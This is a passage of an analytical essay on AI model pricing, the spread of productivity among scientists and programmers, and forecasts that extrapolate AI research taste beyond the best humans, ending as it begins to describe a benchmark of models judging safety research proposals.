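Researchers disagree about how fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls, partly because they track different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell a thousandfold in two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI earlier reported yearly declines by a factor of 9 to 900, depending on the test and the score.

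*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a slower rate. It statistically compares list prices, weighted by use, holding capability, speed and other features constant, and finds that prices fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026, a factor of about 3.4. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar method to January 2025 to July 2026, and its figures imply a fall of roughly 40% a year. Both find that the prices of existing models barely fall. Buyers gain when a developer releases a better model at a similar price.

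A falling price is weak evidence that the rent is disappearing, because computation is also getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about three each year. The price difference between open-weight and closed models sold at the same time is more informative. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so any company with enough chips can sell access to it, and more than 20 companies offer some of these models. Using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models, Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score on a combined index of tests.

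Even so, only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025 came from open models, down from 45% in August. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss important differences in quality, or that buyers may care about brand, privacy and customer support. Part of the 87% may therefore be payment for real advantages, and the rest is rent.

Copying also pushes prices down less neatly than in the contract example. Demirer and colleagues found that a 1% price cut brought in only about 1.1% more use. If buyers saw the hosts of one open model as interchangeable, a host that cut its price slightly would win nearly all the business. Licences can limit copying too. Moonshot AI requires large companies that host its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement, and most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter charged exactly Moonshot's price.

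### What buyers pay for extra capability

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how price rises with capability. Across 152 models, each additional point on the index was associated with a 3.9% higher price, and a ten-point lead with a price about 48% higher. Each added point therefore goes with a larger price increase than the last, but they warn that a point may not be worth the same everywhere on the index. Capability alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices. Whether a model was open or closed made as much difference to its price as about fifty points on the index.

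These are also asking prices, and better models often cost more to run. Like pay, a price is only a lower bound on what buyers expect to gain.

In December 2025 the best model on OpenRouter scored above 70 on the index, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less. The models used for programming scored 51 on average, and those used for translation scored 32. The amount at stake does not fully explain what people pay. Users paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens read for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) and only $0.16 for legal work. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, so law firms may well behave differently.

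The best models' share of tokens understates their share of spending. If a cheap model handles 90% of tokens at $0.10 per million and an expensive one handles the other 10% at $8 per million, the expensive model accounts for 90% of spending.

Developers' revenue is harder to connect to particular releases, but usage gives some indication. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and rival models lost few users. Anthropic gained few extra sales at first, though its customers got a better model. Without the release, it might have lost those customers later, since none of the ten most popular models of December 2025 had existed in February. The release of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, seems to have expanded the market instead.

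Total spending has still grown quickly. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses' spending on direct access to models more than doubled in the first half of 2025, reaching $8.4 billion. The average price per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly level during 2025, so the growth probably came from greater use. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst interviewed in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. If better models make new uses possible, developers can earn more from them without charging more per token.

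### The best model or a good enough one

This evidence may show that buyers pay far more for the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models at 80 times the price of their smallest ones. The evidence may instead show that most tasks need only a good enough model and gain little from further capability. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, which is half the price of Fable 5.2, for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

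The gap between the two models varies by test, which helps explain why both kinds of buyer exist. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, Fable scored 41.3% and Opus scored 21.3%. On a third test, which rates knowledge work by Elo, Opus was slightly ahead.

Suppose an attempt at a task costs $1 with Opus and $2 with Fable, and each model's score is its success rate. At the coding rates, a hundred attempts with Fable cost $100 more and avoid 3.6 failures. Fable is worth the extra money only if a failure costs more than about $28, perhaps because an engineer has to repair the work, so the value of a small advantage depends on the stakes, as it does with chief executives. At the Remote Labor Index rates, Fable avoids 20 failures and is worth the extra money if a failure costs more than $5.

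Price per token can be a misleading measure of cost, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Running one standard set of tests cost $5,324 with GPT-6 Astra and $8,708 with Opus 5.5, although Astra's price per token was more than twice as high. Gemini 4 Argon, at an introductory price, matched Claude Fable 5.1's overall score for less than a fifth of the cost. Anyone who paid for Fable 5.1 must either have wanted something the overall score did not measure or not have compared the two models.

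Firms increasingly choose a model task by task, as the manager does in *Genius on Demand*. Willison quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who found Fable 5 incredible but expensive, and the older Opus "good enough" for most code. Breunig's team then began deciding which model to use for which work. This sorting fits the theory in the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, where low-value users take the cheap open model and high-value users stay with premium ones. Uber limited its staff to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool after using up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Willison calculates that an engineer who reached the limit on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay of Uber's software engineers.

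At any one time, most tasks are better described as needing a model that is "good enough", but that standard has risen. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 30 in January 2025 and 44 by the end of the year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports a similar pattern in spending. Tokens that cost $100 would have cost about $29 a year later at the same capability, but the average price per token fell only enough to bring the bill down to $83. Buyers took most of the improvement as better models rather than as savings, so demand for capability had not levelled off, at least over the range of models on sale in those years.

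## How far the best scientists and programmers lead

Pay and prices reflect what people will spend on better work, so counting what people produce is a more direct test of how much better the work is. Researchers have counted scientists' papers since the 1920s and timed programmers since the 1960s, and in both professions a few people produce far more than most of their colleagues. The productivity tail is the upper end of the distribution of output across people in one occupation. An AI system at the top human professional level does several times the work of one at the median level if the tail is long, but only slightly more if it is short.

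Claims about programmers alone range from 2 to 1 up to 300 to 1, partly because they compare different people. Suppose output in some occupation follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and each standard deviation multiplies output by 1.65. A researcher who tested a small group and a large one would typically find these ratios:

| Comparison | 12 people | 500 people |
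|---|---|---|
| Best to worst | 5 | 21 |
| Best to median | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 75th to 25th percentile | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Testing more people quadruples the gap between the best and the worst, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very fast and someone very slow. The gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles stays the same.

### Counting papers

In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists. The number of authors with n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number with one paper. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and about one had ten. If this rule held exactly, 61% of authors would have one paper and 6% would have ten or more.

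Lotka's law is a power law, so each doubling of the threshold cuts the share of people who reach it by the same proportion, about half in Lotka's case. In a lognormal distribution, each successive doubling cuts the share by a larger proportion. The two invented distributions below have the same median.

| Output compared with the median | People who reach it under a power law | People who reach it under a lognormal |
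|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25% | 24% |
| 4 times | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 8 times | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| 16 times | 3.1% | 0.28% |
| 32 times | 1.6% | 0.026% |

Lognormal and power-law curves predict practically the same number of people at twice the median, but at 32 times the median the power law predicts about sixty times as many. The difference is largest where there are the fewest people to count, so samples often fit both curves. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review by a careers advice organisation, concludes that lognormal distributions usually fit slightly better, but that the data are often insufficient to determine which is correct. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on such distributions, adds that people who report power laws do not always compare them carefully with lognormals.

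Paper counts can also overstate what one person produced, because every co-author gets credit for the whole paper. According to *Productivity of a scientist*, the typical scientist published about two papers a year throughout the twentieth century and about 2.5 by 2015. The increase came from co-authorship, while the number of papers per scientist, counting each paper once, fell. If ten scientists each write one paper and put all ten names on every paper, each has ten publications, but the group has produced only ten papers. The head of a large laboratory can therefore have a very long list of papers without being unusually productive alone.

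### Shockley's chain of abilities

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, proposed an explanation for the long tail in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He examined publication records at laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven and found that the number of publications per researcher roughly followed a lognormal distribution. Some researchers published dozens of times as much as others, which would be very unlikely if output were normally distributed, as height roughly is.

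Shockley suggested that publishing a paper requires several abilities and that their effects multiply. He listed eight. A scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the changes a journal asks for. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight would produce

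1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.5⁸ ≈ 26

times as much. If the effects were added and averaged instead, the same person would produce only 50% more.

Multiplication also explains the lognormal shape. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve.

But the calculation does not show how common a 26-fold lead would be, which depends on how strongly the eight abilities go together. Suppose one scientist in fifty is at least 50% better than the typical scientist at any given ability. If the abilities always went together, one scientist in fifty would have the 26-fold lead. If they were unrelated, and each followed a lognormal distribution, only about one in 300 million would have it. The real relationship is probably somewhere in between, so the model is compatible with both a long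 tail and a fairly short one.

The fit to a lognormal is weak evidence for this particular chain, because other processes produce the same shape. For example, output would also be lognormal if each scientist's output grew by a random percentage each year. Shockley's model shows that a large gap in output doesn't require a large gap in any single ability, but testing whether it describes real scientists would require measuring their abilities.

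### Separating the scientist from luck

A better test follows the same people over many papers. In 2016, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists whose publishing careers lasted at least 20 years. They measured the impact of each paper by its citations after ten years, and modelled it as

impact = Q × p

where Q is a personal factor that stays constant through a career, and p is the potential of the project, which varies at random from paper to paper.

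Luck affects when a scientist's best work comes. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. But luck and the number of papers did not fully explain who had the greatest successes. A model without Q wrongly predicted how the impact of a scientist's best paper rises with the number of their papers and with the average impact of their other papers. The model with Q predicted both well.

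Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. At the typical value of p, a paper by the first received about 25 citations, compared with 8 for the second and 4 for the third. The median physicist in the sample had a Q of about 2.5, so the first physicist's papers typically received about four times as many citations as the median physicist's.

The logarithm of Q had a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.21, and the logarithm of p had a variance of 0.93. In the model, Q therefore explains only about 18% of the variation in impact between single papers, and luck explains the other 82%. If we average the logarithm of impact over 20 papers by each scientist, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93/20, or about 0.05, and Q explains about 82% of the variation in that average. A long record is therefore much stronger evidence about a scientist than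 one famous paper.

Q may reflect something other than ability, though. It was stable between the first and second halves of a career for 95% of the physicists with at least 50 papers, so one lucky paper does not explain it. But lasting advantages could also keep Q stable, such as a job at a famous university or a place in a large field where everybody gets more citations. Sinatra and colleagues looked for a simple explanation of the differences in Q and did not find one. They also caution that their sample leaves out people who quit science early.

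*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) disputes the need for a talent factor. It starts from a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so that papers with many citations attract still more. The original model does not fit the physicists' data, but the article argues that an upgraded version can explain the data without talent. Citation data alone may therefore not be enough to decide between talent and copying.

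80,000 Hours notes that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications. Pupils earn these scores before they have citations or a university laboratory, so neither can explain the scores. The scores could reflect good teaching as well as talent, but both make a person more skilled. This suggests that at least part of the persistent gap between scientists is a real difference in skill, although it does not show how much.

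If research taste is a lasting skill, the model counts it as part of Q. A physicist who always chose projects with twice the usual potential would get a Q twice as high. So although the model treats a project's potential as unrelated to the person who chooses it, this doesn't show that good scientists choose no better than others. The data can't separate skill at choosing projects from skill at carrying them out.

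### What happens when a star dies

Citations and paper counts measure only the work that carries a scientist's name, not the help the scientist gives to others. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, estimated this help by studying what happened to colleagues after 112 eminent life scientists died suddenly. The scientists were 57 years old on average and still active. Each had coauthored papers with an average of 47 other researchers in US medical schools.

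Azoulay and colleagues compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died. After the star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Across 47 people, that loss adds up to the output of about two to four average co-authors, which a count of the star's own papers does not include.

Stars seem to help their colleagues mainly by offering ideas, rather than by using their influence to get them grants and favourable treatment from editors. Losing a star hurt co-authors more when they worked on similar topics. The loss was no greater when the star had close ties to the US government's medical research funder. These results suggest that a star's own publication count understates what the star contributes.

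A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined the fields of 452 life scientists who died early. Collaborators published much less in those fields afterwards, but other scientists published 8.6% more, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Some of the new authors had not worked in the field before. If a star's presence had kept these people out, part of the star's lead came at their expense, much as in a contest. The drop in collaborators' output alone doesn't measure how much science as a whole loses when a star dies.

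### The tenfold programmer

Programmers are easier to compare than scientists because a researcher can give them all the same task. The best-known figures come from an experiment with only twelve people. Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant tested whether programmers worked faster at a terminal or when they had to submit a program and wait two hours for the result. In 1968 they reported that the best programmer was about 20 times as fast as the worst at writing code and more than 25 times as fast at debugging it. Grant and Sackman thought these differences were perhaps the experiment's most important practical finding.

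The largest debugging ratio, 28 to 1, comes from times of 170 hours and 6 hours. Dickey's *Programmer Variability* (1981) reexamined the original data and found that the slow programmer had worked in machine language without a terminal, while the fast one had used a terminal and a much more convenient language. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributed a range of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. Prechelt's *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (1999) excluded fewer people and arrived at 9.5 to 1.

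The idea of the "10x programmer" survived these corrections. Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development* argues that the corrected data still show a tenfold range and lists eight later publications that found similar differences. Guzdial doubts this in *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?*, because some of those studies measured time and others lines of code, and none controlled for training or expertise. Guzdial also discusses a Google executive's remark that a top engineer is worth 300 times the average. That remark is about value, which depends on how many people use the engineer's work as well as on how much better it is.

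Much of the argument over how far the best performers lead comes from confusing their lead over the worst with their lead over the average. *What's Behind the 10x Programmer?* cites studies of various activities in which the best performer was ten times as good as the worst but only 2.5 times as good as the median, and the top half was twice as good as the bottom half.

Prechelt collected work times from 614 people on 61 tasks. A typical member of the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as a typical member of the fastest quarter. The slower half usually took no more than twice as long as the faster half, though the gap was wider for programming from scratch. The ratio also depends on which percentiles are compared. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gets 2.55 between the 75th and 25th percentiles of one sample and 3.7 between the 90th and 50th percentiles of the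 same sample.

### How much a programmer varies from day to day

In all these studies, a good programmer could have scored badly because of one bad day. Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, avoided this problem by using records from a Software Engineering Institute course in which 494 people, most of them professionals, wrote the same ten programs in C. On single programs, the slowest person took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. Over all ten programs, the slowest took about 17 times as long, and half of the programmers were within a factor of two of each other.

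About half the variation in time came from the same programmer's times varying from task to task. Across the tasks, the average programmer's best and worst ranks among the 494 programmers were 249 places apart. All but 12 finished at least one program faster than average. Even after ten tasks, Nichols could be confident only that the top 5% belonged in the top 20%.

Nichols also concluded that very slow performances, not very fast ones, produced most of the spread. This is true of the hours, but it depends on the choice of measure. Suppose three programmers need 5, 10 and 20 hours for the same program, so that each is twice as productive as the next. The slowest is 10 hours from the middle and the fastest is only 5, so the slow programmer looks like the exception. But if we measure output instead, they produce 20, 10 and 5 programs per 100 hours, and the fast programmer looks like the exception.

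In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen (2023) measured output per hour, so the long tail he found was at the top. He combined Nichols's data with three smaller sets, covering 21 tasks. On average, the top half of programmers was 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half, and the 90th percentile was 3.98 times as productive as the 10th. A lognormal distribution fitted best for ten tasks, and a power law whose tail thins out at high values fitted best for another ten. A pure power law fitted best only for the remaining task, which very few people completed.

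Jørgensen attributed 37% of the variation in Nichols's data to differences within the same person, rather than half, probably mainly because he used logarithms, which give less weight to a few extremely slow attempts. To remove this day-to-day variation, he then reduced the average standard deviation of productivity from 55% of the mean to 35%. That correction seems too large. The 37% is a share of the variance, so the standard deviation should be multiplied only by the square root of 0.64, which gives about 44%. Real differences between programmers are therefore smaller than the raw ratios suggest, but not by as much as Jørgensen calculated.

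Jørgensen found no sign that the gap widens with experience. If the best programmers did better because managers gave them better opportunities, we would expect the gap to be larger among people with longer careers. Lasting differences in skill or motivation more easily explain a roughly constant gap.

These experiments may still miss the most important differences, because they use short tasks and leave out people who fail. On one of Jørgensen's tasks, programmers differed mainly in whether they could do it at all. Only 15 of 100 produced an acceptable solution, and among those 15, the 90th percentile was 1.26 times as productive as the 10th, the smallest gap in the study.

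Records from real companies show larger gaps and are harder to interpret. Jørgensen describes a study of almost 200 programmers who worked on one application over 12 years. The top quarter completed 77% of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as everyone else. The most productive programmer completed 8.3% of the tasks, roughly 17 times the average. But not everyone worked on the application full time, and managers may have given the most experienced people tasks they could finish quickly, so part of the gap isn't due to skill.

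### Ordinary jobs and top earners

Workers' output varies more in more complex jobs. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity*, compared many occupations after correcting for measurement error. The standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex jobs and 48% in highly complex ones. If output follows a bell curve, the best worker in a thousand would produce 1.6 times the average in a simple job and 2.5 times the average in a highly complex one. Output varied even more in sales jobs.

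In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, covering more than 600,000 people. A power law fitted their performance better than a bell curve in nearly all the samples. They concluded that a small elite produces a large part of the output.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the result came from the choice of measures. O'Boyle and Aguinis had counted achievements such as articles in leading journals, awards and election victories, which most people in a profession rarely or never attain. Such counts cover only the top of the distribution, which has a long tail even on a bell curve. Of the people at least two standard deviations above average on a bell curve, 94% are below three. Beck and colleagues found distributions much closer to a bell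 curve when they used measures that covered whole jobs and everyone in them.

The reply is convincing about awards and elections, but it doesn't justify using a bell curve for programming performance. All of Jørgensen's 21 samples had a long upper tail, even though everyone in a sample had attempted the same task. O'Boyle and Aguinis also compared the power law only with the bell curve, so a lognormal distribution might have fit better than either. When Joo, Aguinis and Bradley tested more alternatives in 2017, distributions with thinner tails than a pure power law fit most samples best.

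80,000 Hours looks at the share of output that comes from the top performers, without choosing a curve. In many ordinary jobs, the best 10% of workers produce about a quarter of the total. Among the founders of start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, about 1% hold 80% of the equity. Equity measures value in a market where small advantages can decide who wins, so the second figure is much weaker evidence of differences in ability than the first.

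*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on cognitive tests they took as young conscripts. Men with higher scores generally earned more, but above roughly €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites this result as evidence of diminishing returns to intelligence.

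The study is fairly weak evidence for that. High pay depends on the size of the employer, on luck and on choice of career, and many able people choose research over better-paid work. The study shows that the highest earners aren't necessarily the most able people, but not whether a scientist or programmer with a higher score produces more.

### The lead that lasts

The best studies give fairly similar results once they are on the same scale. The table assumes lognormal distributions and compares a person at the 99.9th percentile with the median. For programmers and for physicists' citations per paper, it includes only differences between people that persist from one piece of work to the next.

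| Group | Measure | Variance of the logarithm | One in a thousand compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in highly complex jobs | Output | 0.21 | 4.1 times |
| Programmers in Nichols's data | Output per hour on set tasks | 0.22 | 4.3 times |
| Physicists | Citations per paper | 0.21 | 4.1 times |
| Physicists | Expected citations over a career | 0.72 | 14 times |

The first three rows are close partly by coincidence, since a citation and a finished program are very different units. Still, a persistent lead of about four times seems a reasonable estimate for people who are one in a thousand. That is much larger than the differences of a fraction of a percent that economists infer from chief executives' pay, but much smaller than the hundredfold gaps in pay between AI researchers.

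The career figure for physicists is higher because it multiplies citations per paper by the number of papers, which varies even more between people. Much of that extra lead may come from funding, large laboratories and shared authorship. Some of the four-fold lead in citations per paper may also come from such advantages, because physicists at better institutions get more attention for the same work.

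The programmers' lead is less open to this objection, since they all had the same tasks and recorded their own hours. It probably reflects mostly skill, including skill gained through training and experience. But the measurement covers only routine exercises of a few hours each. A ratio of working times cannot measure the best programmers' lead on work that most programmers cannot finish.

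## Extrapolating beyond the best human

Nobody can count the output of a person far better than the best human, because no such person exists. Forecasters instead take the best people's lead over the median and assume that it keeps growing in the same way above them. The inference has four premises:

1. Skill explains the best people's lead, and researchers have measured that lead correctly.
2. The scale of skill continues above the human range, so a system can be three times as far above the median as the best person is.
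3. Each step up the scale multiplies value by the same factor above the human range as within it.
4. The work itself leaves room for such large gains.

The studies of programmers and physicists moderately support the claim about skill, since both suggest that one person in a thousand has a lasting lead of about four times. The claims about what happens above the human range need other arguments. Some forecasts avoid this problem. For example, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not rely on superhuman research taste.

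### From 3.7 to 51

AI Futures Project makes this inference for research taste. In the model that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, taste determines how much value a researcher gets from each experiment, so a company with better taste learns more from the same computing power. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor:

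taste = 3.7^(s/3.1) ≈ 1.53^s

where s is the number of standard deviations above the median. AI systems follow the same formula, and their s rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

The model places a superintelligent AI researcher, like artificial superintelligence in general, three times as far above the median as the best human. At 9.3 standard deviations, its taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51. A straight line through the same two human points, the median and the best human, would give about 9.

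| Standard deviations above the median | Example | Taste on the exponential | Taste on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Median researcher | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | Best in ten | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 3.1 | Best in a thousand | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | Twice as far above the median | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| 9.3 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 51 | 9.1 |

The system's taste is about 14 times as good as the best human's with an exponential extrapolation, but only 2.5 times as good with a linear one.

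The starting ratio matters just as much, because tripling the distance cubes it. If the best researcher were worth 4.3 times the median, as in the data on programmers, the exponential would give 80 instead of 51. At 14 times the median, the ratio for physicists' citations over a career, it would give about 2,700.

AI Futures Project's model includes a limit on taste, so growth slows as systems approach it, although an exponential remains a good approximation around the human range. The modellers report that such limits usually slow the rise to superintelligence only somewhat. They also say that many of their parameters are intuitive guesses, and data on people cannot show where a limit above the human range lies.

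Taste grows exponentially with standard deviations, but with diminishing returns to effective compute. Redwood Research guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations, which would multiply taste by about 1.66, an elasticity of 0.22. Moving from the best human to the superintelligent AI researcher would then take about 150,000 times as much effective compute and yield 14 times the taste.

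### What twelve people's estimates can show

The evidence for the exponential shape within the human range includes a survey of only 12 people. One of the modellers used their answers to compare the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top researcher. On an exponential, the ratio of the two is 1. The median ratio in the survey was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 people, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

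These figures slightly favour the exponential. On the straight line in the table, taste rises by a factor of 1.53 per standard deviation over the whole range and 1.36 over the upper part, a ratio of 0.89. Twelve answers are too few to reliably distinguish 0.89 from 0.95 or even 1.01. The answers are also opinions about researchers, and people who habitually think of talent in multiples would give answers that fit an exponential whether or not it was true. The modeller warned readers not to give the survey much weight.

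It is also unclear how individual researchers' taste combines into a company's taste. AI Futures Project uses the average. In its model, AI systems replace the researchers they surpass, so the average rises slowly at first and then faster as the systems improve. But a research director's choices guide many other people's experiments, so the best few researchers probably contribute more to the company's taste than an average implies. If so, the company already benefits from much of their taste, and an AI system that only matches them adds less than the model predicts.

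### Counting in ordinary researchers

The forecaster Tom Davidson, who has modelled how quickly AI could improve its own software, uses a different unit, the standard deviation of researcher productivity. Suppose that making researchers one standard deviation more productive helps as much as tripling the number working in parallel. Tripling the number speeds up progress by less than three times, because people duplicate each other's work. If it speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, so does one standard deviation. Davidson then applies that factor to every further standard deviation.

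| Standard deviations above the starting level | Equivalent number of parallel researchers | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times as many | 1.5 times |
| 3.1 | 30 times as many | 3.5 times |
| 9.3 | 27,000 times as many | 43 times |

Davidson's factors of 3 and 1.5 are illustrative. The results are close to AI Futures Project's 3.7 and 51, but the agreement does not confirm them, because both methods assume a constant factor per standard deviation and the two factors happen to be similar.

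Davidson accepts the objection that no number of ordinary researchers can do what one exceptional researcher does, but replies that the method's two unrealistic assumptions should roughly cancel. The first is that quality can be converted into numbers of people, and the second is that adding people keeps helping at the same rate however many there already are. The final speed is right as long as each standard deviation of quality multiplies progress by 1.5.

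The reply answers the objection, but it also makes the parallel researchers unnecessary. The conclusion depends entirely on the factor of 1.5 staying constant, and that is the assumption that needs evidence. AI Futures Project calls parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of taste.

Davidson also compared two estimates of how much a tenfold increase in effective training compute speeds up research. The median settings of Davidson's model implied a factor of 4. A separate calculation gave 2.2, based on a survey of researchers at AI companies and an estimate, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, of the compute needed to move from a worse human expert to a better one. Davidson had first got 1.5 from this calculation by using the survey's figure for replacing a company's actual staff with top researchers, a gain of 2.5 times. After a reader noticed the error, Davidson switched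 to the gain from replacing an all-median staff, which was 6.25 times.

Modest differences in the speedup from each tenfold increase in compute become large as they compound. After five such increases, a factor of 1.5 per increase gives a total speedup of about 8, a factor of 2.2 gives about 50, and a factor of 4 gives about 1,000.

The survey figures also support the worry about averages. If top researchers would be 6.25 times as productive as an all-median staff but only 2.5 times as productive as the actual staff, the actual staff must be 2.5 times as productive as an all-median one. In AI Futures Project's lognormal distribution, the average researcher has only 1.09 times the taste of the median.

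### Beyond the range of the data

Two-thirds of the distance from the median researcher to the superintelligent AI researcher lies above the best human. In that range, curves that fit the same human data can diverge widely, as the generalised means did.

The scale also becomes hard to interpret. Within the human range, a researcher's position in standard deviations comes from counting how many people are better, but at 9.3 standard deviations there is nobody to count. If forecasters place a system at 9.3 because its experiments are worth 51 times the median researcher's, the exponential is true by definition and predicts nothing. It is a prediction only if something else, such as effective compute, determines the system's position. One could then train a series of models and check whether their taste rises by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute.

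One reason to expect the constant factor to continue is that research combines many abilities. In Shockley's explanation of scientists' output, the effects of eight abilities multiply, so someone only 18% better than the median at each would produce 3.7 times the median output. Producing 51 times the median would require being 63% better at each, which sounds far less extraordinary. But the argument requires room for improvement in all eight abilities. If four could not rise above the best human's level, the total would be about 14 times the median instead of 51.

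The curve could also become steeper above the best human. Every researcher competes with others of similar ability, who have already found most of the ideas within their reach. A reader suggested to Davidson that the first system to surpass everyone would easily find many ideas that were nearly impossible for anyone before it. Davidson thought this would probably raise the estimate, and suggested testing it by comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best. If the advantage is real, the gap in their output should be larger than their difference in skill would suggest.

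This is a good reason to doubt that the median-to-best gap captures the whole gain from greater capability. The extra gain may be temporary, though, because many copies of the new system would soon use up the newly reachable ideas. The acceleration would last only if each improvement in capability brought at least as many new ideas within reach as the last one did.

### Tasks that run out of room

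Some tasks have a best possible result. A perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, and a more intelligent player cannot do better. Other tasks contain noise that intelligence cannot remove. If all the available information leaves a candidate with a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster who backs that candidate will still be wrong 30% of the time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that trained people are already close to such limits in many areas, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them at forecasting events like elections.

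Chaotic systems set a softer limit on forecasting. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20. Forecasts can keep improving, but each extra day takes more effort than the last.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, made a broader argument for diminishing returns in March 2026. Chollet regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimal value, rather than a quantity that can grow without limit. Raising it is like making a ball rounder, and a nearly spherical ball can get only a little rounder. Chollet accepts that individual people fall short of the optimum and that machines have faster processing and better memory. But in Chollet's view, people can get most of those benefits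 from external tools, so a machine's lead over a well-equipped group of people should be limited.

Such an optimum may well exist, but the comparison with a ball does not show how close people are to it, which is the disagreement that matters for the value curve. How close they are seems to differ between fields. Election forecasters may be near the limit, but human mathematicians evidently were not, because later in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem they had failed to resolve for 87 years.

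An AI that reaches the ceiling on one task could also switch to another. In Epoch AI's example of research taste, a superstar gets useful insights from three experiments out of ten. A perfect judge of experiments would get them from all ten, which is only 3.3 times as many, but the exponential requires the superintelligent AI researcher to be 14 times as good as the best human. Choosing successful experiments more often cannot produce that lead, so most of it would have to come from experiments that yield much more valuable insights, including some that no person would have proposed.

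How much research taste can improve therefore depends on the part of the job. If good researchers already choose well between existing proposals, there is little room to do better at that. There may be much more room to improve at inventing experiments and finding good questions.

### AI research taste in late 2026

Tests of current systems give very different results for these parts of the job. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident about both and scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

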